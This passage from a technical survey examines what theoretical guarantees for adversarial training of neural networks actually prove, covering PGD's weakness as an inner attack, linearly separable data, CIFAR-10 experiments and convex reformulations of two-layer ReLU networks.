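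Zhang and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by assuming that the training inputs are well separated. All inputs have length 1, any two are at least s apart, and γ is at most s(s − 2ε). They build a function that has nearly the right value throughout every perturbation ball. For each training input, they take a polynomial in the inner product with that input. The polynomial is close to 1 on that input's ball and close to 0 on all the others. They multiply each polynomial by its input's label and add the results. Then they show that a wide ReLU network with weights close to their initial values can approximate the sum.

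The width given by the proof is polynomial, but it is far larger than that of any real network. Random inputs in this setting are about 1.22 apart, so with ε = 0.05, γ can be 1.38. For 50,000 examples and τ = 0.1, the formulas in the proof then allow a polynomial of degree about 300 with coefficients as large as about 10⁵³⁰.

### A small loss against a weak attack

All three conclusions in the table concern the loss under the attack used in training. Gao and colleagues explicitly allow an attack that leaves every input unchanged. With that attack, the theorem is about ordinary training and does not guarantee robustness.

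PGD can leave the same gap. Suppose there are two training inputs, (1, 0.1) with label 1 and (−1, −0.1) with label −1, and the perturbation radius is 0.5. A linear model with weights (0, 100) gives z = y f = 10 on both, so its cross-entropy loss is about 0.00005. Ten PGD steps of size 0.1 from zero barely move the inputs, because the derivative of the loss is so small, and they raise the loss only to about 0.00008. But changing the second coordinate by 0.5 can lower z to −40, where the loss is 40. The model therefore has almost no loss against this PGD attack, even though perturbations within the radius can make it misclassify both inputs. The weights (100, 0) would have kept z at 50 or more for every allowed perturbation of either input, but training won't reach them from (0, 100), because the training gradient is tiny too.

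Suppose the network's output under the attack used is always within s of its output under the strongest attack, and the loss changes no faster than the output. Then the robust loss is at most s above the loss under the attack used. So to turn the theorems into guarantees of robustness, we would need to know that PGD comes close to the global minimum on the trained network.

The results for random weights don't supply this, even though training hardly moves any single weight. In Zhang and colleagues' scaling, the output weights are ±m^(−1/3) and the untrained output has size about m^(−1/3), which is close to zero in a wide network. Each hidden weight vector may move by at most D/m^(2/3). If all m neurons move in a coordinated way, their effects add up to a change in the output of about

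m · m^(−1/3) · D/m^(2/3) = D.

The trained network's output therefore comes almost entirely from these coordinated changes. The estimates for random networks don't apply here because they rely on independent weights cancelling each other's effects.

Mianjy and Arora say that both earlier papers assume access to optimal attacks. The theorems don't need that assumption, but they bound the robust loss itself only when the attack is optimal.

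### Linearly separable data

Mianjy and Arora analyze PGD throughout training, for two-layer leaky ReLU networks of any width. They assume that a hyperplane separates the classes and that every input is at least a distance μ > ε from it. As they note, a linear classifier would be enough for such data. The number of training steps they need grows like 1/((μ − ε)²τ²).

Most of the proof works for any attack. Since ε is less than μ, every perturbed input stays on the correct side of the hyperplane, at least μ − ε away from it. Each training step therefore turns the hidden weights towards a fixed reference network that classifies all these inputs correctly. This alignment grows in proportion to the sum of the loss derivatives, while the length of the weight vector grows only as the square root of the number of steps. The alignment can't exceed that length, so the loss derivatives must eventually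 become small. At some point during training, their average over new examples perturbed by the attack used in training is at most τ in expectation.

If the attack always found the global minimum of F, the proof would be almost finished. Every flipped label contributes a derivative of at least 1/2, so the strongest attack could flip at most a fraction 2τ of the labels. This would hold for every positive slope α of the leaky ReLU.

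With PGD, Mianjy and Arora have to use their convergence theorem, which applies only to inputs where the strongest attack causes misclassification by a certain margin. Their final result bounds the fraction of such inputs by 2τ. As the earlier check of that theorem showed, the margin is so large that no correctly classified input can reach it when the slope α is at most 1/2. For those slopes, the result doesn't rule out that every correctly classified input can be misclassified after a small perturbation. The conclusion is weaker only because there is no better guarantee for PGD.

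### How strong the training attack must be in practice

Experiments suggest that training works well with attacks that are far from perfect. Mianjy and Arora trained deep residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps, using either the usual loss or a multiclass version of the reflected loss in the attack. They tested every network with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255. The table shows the results for networks trained with the same limit.

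| PGD steps in training | Robust accuracy, usual loss | Robust accuracy, reflected loss | Accuracy without an attack, usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 90.5% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 34.2% | 87.7% |
| 16 | 48.9% | 48.8% | 78.4% |
| 32 | 48.9% | 48.8% | 77.9% |

Across four training limits and four numbers of steps, the choice of loss never changed robust accuracy by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Training clearly needs an attack that gets reasonably far, since two steps gave less than half the robust accuracy of 16, but using more than 16 steps brought no further benefit.

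The test also used PGD to measure robustness, so if some perturbations are hard for PGD to find, both training and testing would miss them. This happened in their experiment with handwritten zeros and ones. After training against ordinary Euclidean PGD, the network still had an error rate of 3.4% under the reflected attack. Training against the reflected attack reduced this to 0.8%, so a stronger training attack did make the network more robust in this case.

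But training with even the weak attack produced most of the improvement, since the rate without adversarial training was 25.6%. Ordinary PGD was probably a stronger attack early in training than on the finished networks, because an untrained network's predictions are not yet confident and the derivative of the loss is still large. Mianjy and Arora conclude that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack.

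How closely the inner search should converge may also change during training. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* used its stationarity measure to study this and found that well-converged perturbations matter late in training but are unnecessary early on, when they can even reduce final robustness. Its training method therefore starts with loosely converged perturbations and gradually requires closer convergence.

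But the measure can be small even when the attack is weak. For the linear model with weights (0, 100), it is about 0.002 before PGD takes its first step. A training method that stops the search once the measure falls below some threshold could accept the unperturbed input as converged, even though the strongest attack has a loss of 40.

With more than two classes, the global minimum of F may be the wrong target, because the perturbation with the highest loss need not change the predicted label. Cevher's BETA (best targeted attack) method doesn't use cross-entropy loss to search for perturbations. For each wrong class, it searches for the perturbation that raises that class's output furthest above the correct class's output. It then trains the weights with cross-entropy on the most successful of these perturbations. In Cevher's experiments, this prevented robust overfitting, where robust accuracy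 on test images falls late in training. The attack must still solve a non-convex problem for every wrong class, so it isn't guaranteed to find the global minimum.

Approximate solutions are much harder to justify in evaluation than in training. If training misses a perturbation, the next pass through the data attacks new weights from a new starting point and may find it, but if an evaluator misses one, the reported robustness is too high. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to inexact attacks, but notes that training with them works well in practice. An evaluator has to establish that the training worked.

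*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, which also limits perturbations by a measure of perceived difference between images, shows how much the solver matters. With the cross-entropy loss, a projected gradient method succeeded on 25.5% of the samples and the paper's own solver on 93.6%. The paper also finds that combining several attacks can give a lower robust accuracy than any one of them alone. It recommends a varied set of solvers and favors measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example over measuring accuracy at one fixed radius.

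### Training without a search

We can avoid searching for the strongest attack on a two-layer ReLU network by training only networks for which that attack has a formula. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) does this with a convex reformulation of training. On a fixed training set, each hidden neuron is on for some inputs and off for the others. Once we fix this pattern, the neuron's outputs on the training set are linear in its weights. The convex problem has separate weight vectors for every possible pattern, and constraints that force each vector to produce its pattern.

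To make the network robust, the constraints must hold throughout every perturbation ball. In the Euclidean case, a neuron with weight vector v that is on at the training input x must satisfy

v·x ≥ ε‖v‖,

and one that is off must satisfy v·x ≤ −ε‖v‖. No kink then crosses any of the balls, so the network is affine on each of them and one gradient step of length ε finds the strongest attack. If u is the gradient of the output at x, the worst hinge loss, a common loss for labels 1 and −1, is

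max(0, 1 − y u·x + ε‖u‖).

This problem is convex in the weights, so a convex solver can find the best network that satisfies the constraints. The robust loss the solver computes on the training set is exact.

The constraints can exclude networks with lower robust loss. For example, they exclude the two-neuron network with the spurious minimum because one of its kinks passes within 0.1 of the input, which is inside the perturbation radius of 1. The minimum of the convex problem is therefore only an upper bound on the lowest robust loss a two-layer network could achieve.

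The number of patterns is an even bigger obstacle. For 1,000 inputs in general position with only 10 coordinates each, hyperplanes through the origin can produce about 5 × 10²¹ different patterns. Bai and colleagues therefore use a random sample of patterns, which makes the problem manageable but may leave out patterns required for the best network. The exact formula also covers only the training inputs. Kinks can still cross the ball around a new image, so finding the strongest attack there again requires a search.
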